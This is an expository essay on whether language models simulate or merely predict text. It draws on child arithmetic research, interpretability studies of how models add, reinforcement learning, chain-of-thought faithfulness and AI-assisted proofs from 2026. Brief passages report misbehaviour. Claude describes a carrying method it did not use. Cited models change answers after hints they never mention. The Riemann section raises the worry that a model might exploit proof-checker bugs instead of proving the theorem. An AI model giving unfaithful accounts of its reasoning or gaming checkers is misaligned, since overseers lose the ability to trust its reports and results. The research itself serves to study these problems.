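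With the generated images, the network made half of its total improvement on verbs after about 500 training steps when it practised only naming, and after about 340 when it spent half of its time on backward simulation. For nouns, backward simulation reduced the number of steps only from about 490 to 470. The benefit disappeared when naming made up only a third of the practice, so simulating the action was no substitute for learning from sentences.

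Networks learned verbs that name a result, such as "slice" and "fill", in roughly 20% to 30% fewer steps when half of the practice was simulation. Simulation hardly sped up the learning of verbs that name a manner of doing something, such as "lick". Two still images can show that a banana is now in slices, but they show little about how a tongue moves. Backward simulation helped more than forward simulation, perhaps because a network can predict a later image fairly well by copying most of the earlier one.

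Extra practice with images might have produced these gains even if the network ignored the actions. To check, Ma and colleagues trained other copies on the same images but gave each simulation example the wrong sentence, taken from another action that began with the same image. These copies' word predictions depended less on which outcome they saw, so part of what the original networks learned came from matching actions to their results.

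The contrast between verbs and nouns is less clear in the real videos. Mixing in both kinds of simulation lowered the surprisal of result verbs by 0.28 bits and that of the nouns in the same sentences by 0.25 bits. In sentences with manner verbs, surprisal fell slightly more for the nouns than for the verbs. The networks were also far from fluent. For new combinations of verb and noun in the generated images, the better networks gave the correct verb a typical probability of about 1 in 265.

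Ma and colleagues' experiment is the most direct support here for Bennett's idea that simulating events helps a learner acquire words, although they do not present the network as a model of how children learn, and it handles only one action at a time. The experiment also weakens his contrast between simulation and sequence prediction, because the network learned to simulate by predicting the next item in a sequence. GPT-3 also learned by predicting the next item, but its sequences, unlike this network's, did not include the banana before and after someone sliced it.

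## How children and language models learn arithmetic

Bennett argues that children attach number words to quantities they can already picture, while GPT-3 had only written sums to learn from. But children usually learn the number words as a sequence too, long before they know what the words mean.

### Reciting numbers and knowing what they mean

Children start to recite the count list at about two. *Counting, Cardinality and Conservation in Autistic Children* (Polo-Blanco, Fernández-Cobos and Vicente, 2026) compares the list at this age to a memorized rhyme. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emma, who is two and a half and has three crackers. When her father asks how many she has, she answers "one, two, three", but when he asks for two of them, she hands him all three.

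The psychologist Karen Wynn asked children to hand her a particular number of objects. Many three-year-olds who could count to five failed to hand over five things, as Lê and Noël (2020) recount in *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development*. In Wynn's account, a child first becomes a "one-knower", who can hand over one object on request but no larger number. Several months later the child can also hand over two, and after several more months three. Then, usually at three or four years old, the child grasps the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the number of things in the set. The child no longer has to learn each number separately, because every word in the counting list means one more than the word before it.

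The stages are less distinct than this suggests. Children who can reliably hand over only two or three objects still do better than chance at pointing to the picture that matches a larger number. Silver and colleagues showed 143 three- and four-year-olds pairs of pictures and asked, for example, which one had four ducks. The children did better when the numbers were small and when one was much larger than the other. This fits with infants' ability to keep track of up to three or four objects exactly and their rough sense of larger quantities, which makes 8 dots easier to tell from 16 than from 12.

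These early abilities support Bennett's claim that children attach number words to something they already have. The order of learning supports it less well, because children learn the sequence of number words first and later use it to work out what many of the words mean. A child learns what "thirty-seven" means from its place in the list rather than by being shown thirty-seven things, much as Piantadosi and Hill would expect of a word whose meaning lies in its relations to other words.

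Knowing the number words in order is not enough to understand numbers. In Vietnamese, eleven is "ten-one" and thirty is "three-ten", so the number words are easier to learn than in French. Lê and Noël compared 104 Vietnamese children with 104 French-speaking Belgian children, aged three and a half to five and a half. The Vietnamese children were better at reciting numbers, but no better at handing over a given number of objects, comparing numbers or adding.

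Grammar may have held the Vietnamese children back. English and French mark the difference between one thing and several, as in "dog" and "dogs", while Vietnamese and Mandarin do not. Lê and Noël cite a study in which children learning Mandarin understood "one" three to six months later than children learning English. If grammar explains the delay, children learn part of a number word's meaning from the form of sentences, which a language model also receives.

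### From fingers to memory

Children often discover for themselves how to add on their fingers. To add 3 and 2 by "counting all", a child raises three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then counts them all from one. Later the child "counts on" from 3, raising one finger for "four" and another for "five". The quickest version starts from the larger number, so that 2 + 5 takes two steps instead of five. Eventually most people answer small sums without fingers. Psychologists have proposed both that people recall the answer and that they count so automatically that it feels like recall.

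Counting all is a good example of what Bennett means, since the fingers stand for both quantities and the child finds the answer by combining them. Counting on fits less well, because the child no longer uses fingers to show the first number, only to keep track of the steps taken along the list. As children get better at addition, they rely less on a model of the quantities and more on a sequence they know by heart.

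In *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners*, Poletti, Krenger and colleagues (2024) tested whether using fingers helps children more than memorizing sums does. In their third experiment, nine French kindergarten classes spent six ten-minute sessions on the same 15 sums. Teachers in four classes showed the children how to raise fingers for both numbers and count them all. In the other five, the children repeated each sum aloud with its answer, then supplied the answer when the teacher hid it. The test used six sums with the numbers reversed, so a child who had practised 3 + 2 had to solve 2 + 3. The table shows the results for children who had not used their fingers before the training.

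| Training | Children | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on fingers | 9 | 22.2% | 90.7% |
| Memorizing sums | 22 | 15.9% | 39.4% |

The difference is very large, but it comes from only nine children, who answered six sums each and got 12 of the 54 right before the training and 49 after. The researchers also excluded 18 of the 48 children in the finger-counting classes for missing a test, compared with 2 of the 56 in the other classes. If the excluded children were mostly weak at arithmetic, the finger-counting group would look better than it should. The teachers also ran the tests themselves and knew which training their class had received.

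A larger experiment gives strong evidence that finger counting helps children add. Among 86 children who had not used their fingers, training raised the share of correct answers from 37% to 77%, while 45 similar children without training went from 40% to 48%. The trained children did about as well six weeks later. Most of the gain came from the 64 who started counting on their fingers, whose share of correct answers rose from 33% to 87%. Of the 22 who did not, nine were already good at adding in their heads. The other 13 got only about a fifth of the sums right before and after training, and Poletti and colleagues suggest that they may not have understood numbers well enough to use the method.

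The comparison with memorizing therefore rests on a small and uneven experiment, though Bennett would predict its result. The children who memorized sums had learned something like GPT-3's training text, and most could not use "3 plus 2 equals 5" to answer 2 + 3. But the experiment compares a general method with a list of facts, not simulation with sequence learning. A child could follow the steps of finger counting without thinking about quantities, and Poletti and colleagues acknowledge that they may have taught some children only a procedure. A language model might also learn a method from text, if the text contains enough sums to make the method useful.

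### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020. The scores below, which *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces, are for prompts that included some worked examples.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

Bennett says GPT-3 could complete 1 + 1 because it had seen it "a billion times". Repetition might also explain the two-digit scores, since the numbers below 100 form only 10,000 sums, but it is a poor explanation of the three-digit scores, since the numbers below 1,000 form a million. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. GPT-3 answered about 80% correctly, so it cannot have copied more than a few answers from sums written in those ways. The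 search would have missed sums set out in columns, but these are unlikely to account for the other correct answers.

GPT-3 had not learned the school method either. It scored 80.4% on sums with three columns. If it had been adding column by column with occasional slips, that score would imply that it got each column right about 93% of the time. It should then have scored about 70% on five columns (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), but it scored 9.3%. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) attributes this partly to tokenizers, which cut long numbers into pieces in unpredictable ways, so the digits that belong in one column may be in different positions within their tokens. The same survey reports that models' accuracy is closely related to how often the numbers in a sum appear in text. GPT-3 could add some very large numbers if they were familiar, such as 12345678 and 87654321. Someone using the school method would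 find these no easier than other eight-digit numbers that need no carrying.

Few people could add two five-digit numbers in their heads and immediately start reading out the answer from the left, which is what these tests required of GPT-3. Its low scores on long sums are therefore weak evidence that it differs from people, but they do show that whatever it had learned worked only over a limited range.

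Later models do much better without being larger. Gemma-2-2b-it, with roughly 2 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, gets about 98% of three-digit additions right, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). But a high score doesn't mean that a model has one general rule. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines a closely related model, Gemma-2-2b, on numbers of different lengths and reports that, contrary to expectation, it had not learned general rules for addition.

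### Many rough rules

Researchers can examine how newer models add because their developers have published the weights. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models that had learned arithmetic only from ordinary pretraining. Their main example was Llama 3 8B, which reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find which parts of the network mattered, they gave it a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one part's activity with its activity from a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed.

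A few of these parts copy the two numbers and the operation to the position where the model will write the answer. Neurons in the second half of the network then make some answers more likely than others. About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to do well. Nikankin and colleagues recorded which problems activated each neuron and found that most responded to simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely.

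A network can usually pick out the right answer by combining hundreds of neurons, even though each neuron is compatible with many wrong answers. In a simplified example for 226 − 68, one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 160, and a third boosts results that end in 8. All three boost the correct answer, 158, while 168 and 151 each get a boost from only two.

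To check that the model used these patterns, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that responded to one of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums. The model still got many answers right because each sum fits several patterns. When it answered wrongly, there was no shortage of active, relevant neurons, but on average their total support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

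Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorize answers nor follow a robust algorithm. Their method would have had trouble finding patterns they had not thought to look for, but 91% of the important neurons matched a pattern they had defined.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama models use many of the same heuristic neurons whether a problem is written as a bare sum, a word problem or a line of computer code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may already have contained the answer, so this doesn't explain why the model failed. But it suggests that the model represents the answer in much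 the same way however the problem is written.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single method. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

These models represent a number partly by its position along a line, which gives its size, and partly by its position on several circles. On one circle the numbers go all the way round every 10 steps, so 6, 16 and 26 share a position, just as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. do on a clock. Other circles repeat every 2, 5 and 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The angle of the number n on a circle that repeats every T steps is

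angle = 360° × n / T,

with full turns removed. To add two numbers, a system can add their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle that repeats every 100 steps gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The line helps with totals above 99, because 19 and 119 have the same position on all the circles.

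Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing its activity for a number with values calculated from the formula. The replacement preserved most of the information the model needed. Removing the helix harmed the model's addition about as much as removing all the activity for that number. They also found that some layers bring the two numbers together, later ones form a helix for the total, and the last ones turn it into an answer. They could not work out exactly how the network combines the angles, but they suspect that it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

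The helix and the bag of heuristics may be two descriptions of the same process. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that responds to a number's position on the circle that repeats every 2 steps would look like a detector of even numbers, and one that responds to its position on the circle that repeats every 10 steps would look like a detector of last digits. But Nikankin and colleagues think such repeating patterns are only part of what the models use.

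Models also differ in how much they rely on circles. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that repeating patterns accounted for 84% of the effect they could produce by changing a number inside Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma 4 12B. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, but it represents the whole result before it writes the first digit. The researchers showed this by taking pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and exchanging a part of the model's activity that hardly affects the digit it is about to write. Gemma still wrote the 5, but its next digit matched the exchanged number in 77.6% of cases.

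### Adding 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers, 36 and 59. It reports that the model works along two paths at once. One estimates the total, and the other calculates its last digit. If the estimate narrows the total to between 90 and 99, the last digit determines the answer, because only 95 in that range ends in 5.

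When someone asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method that schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of adding. Pretraining would produce this mismatch because people who explain such sums write about carrying. A model lowers its loss by predicting that explanation, whatever its own method is. Nobody had written about the two paths, so the model had no text from which to learn to describe them.

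People's accounts of their own methods are not fully reliable either. The psychologists Lucidi and Thevenot reported in 2014 that people's questionnaire answers about counting on their fingers contradicted what they did. Researchers also debate whether adults recall small sums or count very quickly, which would be easy to settle if adults could observe which they were doing. But someone who has just added two numbers on paper can usually describe the steps correctly, because the carried 1 is written on the page.

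Anthropic's evidence is also limited because, by the company's own account, its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and some of the findings may be artifacts of the researchers' tools. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also supports the idea that models handle digits separately. It found separate pathways for different digit positions in models such as Llama 3 8B, even though these models read a number like 147 as one token.

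### Estimating what to carry

Carrying is harder to avoid with longer numbers. Pupils add the units first so that they know what to carry into the next column. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, even though that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, deals with this when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

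A shorter sum shows the problem. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. To write the hundreds digit, one needs to know how much the other columns contribute, in units of a hundred:

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

A pupil would carry the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 6 and the total is 651. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activity varies smoothly with the full value, here 1.51, instead of jumping between 0, 1 and 2. They propose that the model estimates this value with some random error and then rounds it down.

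If so, mistakes should be common when the value is close to a whole number. The researchers estimated the standard deviation of the error at about 0.05. If the true value is 0.98, there is nothing to carry, but an error of more than 0.02 would push the estimate past 1, which should happen about 34% of the time. A value of 1.51 is so far from 1 and 2 that the model should hardly ever get it wrong. The actual mistakes followed this pattern fairly closely, being most frequent near whole numbers and least frequent halfway between them. Most were off by one.

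Wen and colleagues got more direct evidence by altering the model's activity. When they shifted it towards a higher carry, the model wrote a higher digit, and a smaller shift was enough when the model's estimate of the carry was already near a whole number. They also tried to correct the model's answers by reading the column totals and carries from its activity and adding them, which got about 87% of digits right. Using the true carries instead raised this to 96%, while using the true column totals raised it only to 90.5%. Adding up a single column is therefore fairly easy for the model, and most of its mistakes come from estimating the carry.

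### Memory, rules and estimates

These models add using something between memory and a single general rule, and the mixture depends on the sum. They solve far more sums than they could have copied, so memory alone can't explain how they add. A single rule can't explain it either, because their accuracy depends on how long the numbers are and sometimes on how familiar they are. For numbers below 100, adding angles is a method that covers every case, though imprecise angles can make the answer wrong. For three ten-digit numbers, the model has to estimate something that a pupil would work out exactly.

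Adding by rotation also fits Craik's description of simulation. The network translates two numbers into positions, combines the positions by a rule that mirrors addition, and translates the result back into a number. Kelvin's tide predictor also worked by combining repeating movements. GPT-J learned to add this way from next-token prediction, without fingers or stones to count and without further training by reward. Neither team examined GPT-3, but GPT-J's helix is good evidence that a system trained only on text can simulate a sum. None of these experiments tests whether a model connects "five" with five objects, which is the part of Bennett's account that children's early learning supports best.

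Adults also use a mixture of methods. They may remember 3 + 2, but for 36 + 59 they might add 60 and take away 1, and they could reject an answer of 195 from a rough sense of size alone. Lê and Noël describe evidence that children can estimate the sum of two numbers before they are taught arithmetic. Claude's two paths, one rough and one exact, resemble this combination of estimation and exact methods, though nothing suggests that they work in the same way as a child's sense of quantity.

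People and language models differ most clearly when quick methods fail. An adult who cannot add two long numbers at a glance can add them column by column, using the same rule for ten digits as for two. A model that has to answer at once cannot do this, even if it can describe the rule well. It needs room to write out the steps, so that each carry is in the text before the model uses it.

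## Whether models trained to reason still only predict text

Developers now let language models write out their reasoning steps, and since about 2024 they have also trained them to do this well. GPT-3 learned only by predicting existing text, but its successors go through a further stage in which they write their own text and a program scores the result.

### Learning from checked answers

This stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In simplified form, it works like this:

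1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can verify, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at a problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker looks at each final answer and gives it a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem.
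5. It shifts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse attempts become less probable.

One way to write the loss for a single attempt is

loss = −(score − average score) × log p(attempt),

where p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to the whole sequence of tokens. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. The bracket is then 0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Pretraining uses the same formula with 1 in place of the bracket and somebody else's text in place of the attempt.

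The change matters because text contains mistakes. A model lowers its pretraining loss by predicting the wrong answer "ten cents" wherever people tend to write it after the bat-and-ball problem. A checker scores that answer 0 however common it is. Reward can also make a model more likely to produce a sequence of steps that nobody has written down. After enough of this training, a model's probabilities are no longer estimates of how a piece of human text would continue. The model still produces one token at a time, so "next-token prediction" describes the form of its output better than what it learned to do.

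Reward can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts will all fail about 99% of the time. Every score then equals the average, and the weights do not change, so pretraining must first make success reasonably likely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) cites work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that models often have many of the mechanisms for reasoning before reinforcement learning, which mostly gets them to use these more productively. A checker that scores only the answer also rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

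### What the written steps add

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. This is why Othello-GPT, with eight layers, could not update its board move by move.

A model can get around the limit by writing tokens. Each token comes out of the last layer and goes back in at the first, so the network can start a new calculation from a finished result. The result also stays in the text, where later steps can look it up. In the stories about a door that people toggle, a model that writes "open" or "closed" after each report only has to work out the effect of one toggle at a time.

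Bennett's equation needs just a few lines:

1. The equation is 3x + 1 = 3.
2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 3x = 2.
3. Dividing each side by 3 gives x = 2/3.
4. As a check, 3 × 2/3 + 1 = 3.

Each line can be worked out from the one before it. GPT-3 had to go straight from the first line to the answer, and it answered 1. Written steps can also contain mistakes. If the second line said 3x = 3, dividing correctly would give the same wrong answer as GPT-3, but the check would catch the mistake. If attempts that include a check reach the right answer more often, reward will make checking more common without anyone having to teach it.

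### Whether the steps are a simulation

Bennett called solving this equation an inner simulation of shifting values. The written version has the parts that Craik described: a state (the equation), a rule of change (subtracting the same amount from each side), and a resulting state (the new equation). The same steps also handle alternatives. If the 1 becomes a 2, they give 3x = 1 and x = 1/3. People do most of their algebra on a page too, which weakens the objection Bennett might raise that these steps are not inside a mind.

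One objection is that the steps are only words, and that a model might write "subtract 1 from each side" because solutions usually contain that phrase, like the pupil who recites a proof. This objection is fairly weak for algebra, because the symbols describe the problem completely and a step that follows the rules is correct whatever prompted it. It is much stronger for a tower of blocks. The sentence "The top block slides off" records an outcome, but something else must have worked out that the block would slide. Written steps can keep track of a simulation of the tower, but a few sentences leave out most of the positions and forces that determine what happens next.

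Another objection is that the written steps may not be the ones that determine the answer. Dalton cites experiments in which models changed their answers after receiving a hint and did not mention the hint in their chain of thought. Other researchers found that models could reach the final answer without many of the tokens they had written, though this was less true of harder problems. If the answer would have been the same without the steps, they are a commentary on the calculation, even if they look like a simulation. Researchers can test this by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

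### Hiding the carried 1

Dalton did this for addition in November 2026, using Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. He compared the versions from after instruction tuning, after further training on preferences between answers, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The problems were sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, 128 of each length. Each version had to give the answer alone in one test and reason step by step in another.

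Writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain among the versions. But this gain was not significantly larger than the instruction-tuned version's. The comparison also excluded problems on which a version failed to finish either answer within 2,048 tokens. That left 383 problems for the instruction-tuned version and only 291 for the final one, which often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums.

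Dalton then gave each version steps that another version had written. All three did best with steps from the final version, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. The later training had apparently made the model better at writing useful steps, but the earliest version could already use them.

The model's internal activity had changed much less. Probes could read the carries from it about as well before reinforcement learning as after. Editing the carries rarely produced exactly the answer that the changed carry should give. In 64 pairs of problems, the better of two methods did so in 12.5% of cases for the final version and 1.6% for the instruction-tuned one, and the other method never did. Edits to Othello-GPT's board worked far better, so there is only weak evidence that Olmo uses the carries that probes find. It may store them in a form that these edits missed.

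The most informative test stopped the network from using chosen parts of its own written steps. Hiding a line that used a carry, such as one that adds 2, 4 and a carried 1, changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random line. But the line before it usually stated the carry too. When Dalton hid both lines, the final version's digit changed much more often than when he hid a random pair. A line can therefore seem unnecessary just because a neighboring line contains the same information.

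This is some evidence that the model uses the written carry as a pupil uses the small 1 written above a column. Hiding both lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry may not explain the whole effect. The result comes from one small model, and its stages of training differed in their data as well as their method. In subtraction, the written borrows did not stand out as clearly. For addition at least, the written steps seem to be part of the calculation and not just a description of it.

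### New mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems that nobody had solved before. A model might have learned the steps of addition from textbooks, but it cannot have copied the solutions to these problems.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs, as the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the number never exceeds n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+c), for some fixed c > 0. The construction treats the points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart exactly when their difference has magnitude 1, and it uses algebraic number theory to find many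 such differences.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and seven other mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go. People then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. People had also posed the problem and developed the number theory.

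The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how such a function stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another set of polynomials can always undo the function. By July 2026, people working with the AI model Fable had a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it mostly means multiplying out polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

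The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much harder to check. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

extended to complex numbers *s*. The points where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann thought it very likely that all the zeros whose real part is between 0 and 1 have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. As Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains, Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results.

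A program like this can show that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof met four conditions:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
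- Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, some of which outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why one checker was not enough. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner had also just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

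Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he says that he had been combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. He says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested how long a certain chain of constructions had to be, and Alpöge thought that this line alone would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result that OpenAI had announced. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone.

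Marcus may be right about this proof, but the amount of guidance varies from proof to proof. The unit distance disproof needed little guidance. An earlier paper from August 2026, on the zeros of the same function, names Claude as its author. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Claude with the argument and its verification. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version.

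These results refute the claim that systems built on text prediction cannot do new mathematics. They are weaker evidence about text prediction alone, because today's leading models have also learned from reward. They also do not show that the systems learn as people do, since the validity of a proof does not depend on what produced it, and a mathematician reaches the same level after reading a tiny fraction of the text.

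The Riemann proof also shows the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge has not released a version for people to read. He expects others to simplify it a great deal.

### Einstein's lift

All three problems came with a precise statement to prove or disprove. In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the deepest discoveries do not start with one. He uses Peirce's three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction finds rules in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot make the jump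 that abduction requires.

His case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity:

1. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and there was hardly any. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had put down to an undiscovered planet.
2. Deduction needs starting assumptions, and the new assumptions were exactly what was missing.
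3. Einstein found the most important one by imagining what an observer would feel. Someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space sees every dropped object reach the floor as if gravity were pulling it. He concluded that, locally, acceleration and gravity are equivalent.
4. A language model has no bodily experience of falling to draw on, so it cannot find assumptions this way.

Zahavy grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. To help AI systems arrive at such assumptions, he proposes world models they can act in, where a system could cut the cable of Einstein's imagined lift and see what happens. LeCun has a similar aim for his architecture, which learns to predict the results of a robot's movements.

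This is close to Bennett's view, though the example is a new theory of gravity rather than a windowless basement. It also fits the mathematical results better than one might expect. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the thing to simulate is "the abstract landscape of formal systems". He had also expected models to become good at proving stated theorems. But his line between deduction and abduction is hard to draw here. Checking the unit distance proof is deduction, but turning to algebraic number theory to answer a question about points in a plane looks more like abduction, and the model did that without a body.

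The best reply is an example from physics that Balani and Panda (2026) give in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. In 1900, Max Planck was trying to explain the light that hot objects give off. He solved the problem by assuming that energy comes in portions of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant. This assumption became one of the founding ideas of modern physics. It was as radical as Einstein's, and Planck did not reach it by imagining a bodily sensation, so embodied simulation is not a general requirement for creative leaps.

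Zahavy could answer that Planck had measurements that the existing theory failed to fit, while Einstein had almost none. That would narrow his claim to discoveries made with very little data. Even then, Balani and Panda report that two other critics, Farmer and Zheng-Xin, point to other routes to general relativity. So embodied simulation may explain how Einstein reached the theory without being the only way to reach it.

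Balani and Panda do not think language models can make the jump either. They argue that a system needs a physical mechanism that gives its errors serious enough consequences to force it to revise its ideas, and that a model whose weights stay fixed while it answers has no such mechanism. Planck's example does not support this part of their argument, since it shows only that a body was unnecessary. Reinforcement learning does penalize errors, but only during training.

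Some evidence suggests that models can propose good explanations. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that an AI system called Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses, and that some of their predictions later held up in the laboratory. Zahavy could say that these were new ideas within an existing science, not new foundations for one. He asks whether an AI system with only the knowledge available to Einstein could invent general relativity. Testing present models cannot settle this, because their training data includes many explanations of the theory. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before Einstein thought of the falling observer in 1907.

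## What the difference changes in judging AI systems

People who use a language model need to know whether to trust its answer and what they can infer from a test score about its later answers. Few of them need to know whether it could rediscover general relativity.

### Which answers to trust

Queloz and Beckmann argue that nobody can decide which answers to trust without some notion of understanding, even if they reject the word. They return to the doctor with the puzzling patient:

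1. The doctor decides that the model only matches patterns and that "understanding" is the wrong word for what it does.
2. Good and bad diagnoses then both come from matching patterns, so she still has to tell them apart.
3. She can trust pattern matching that follows how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments depend on one another.
4. People draw the same line when they contrast understanding a disease with parroting medical language, so she has brought the notion back under another name.

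This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks "it only matches patterns" settles whether to trust a model, but it is less convincing as an account of understanding. A pocket calculator follows the structure of arithmetic, and people trust it, but hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Harnad could accept all four steps and still say that the reliable machinery the doctor needs does not amount to understanding.

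Queloz and Beckmann propose judging a language model's understanding one mechanism at a time. They compare the model to a jury that sits for several days, with each day standing for a layer of the network. New jurors arrive each morning and have only the notes that earlier jurors left. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury must return a single verdict. Whether to trust that verdict depends on which jurors' notes determined it.

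Researchers can sometimes find out how a model reached its answer. In one experiment, they described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and severe abdominal pain. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about, it suggested visual disturbances. They found that the model reached this answer through an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When they suppressed this representation, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis. By contrast, a version of GPT-2 that sorted film reviews into positive and negative did well partly by relying on actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed its classification.

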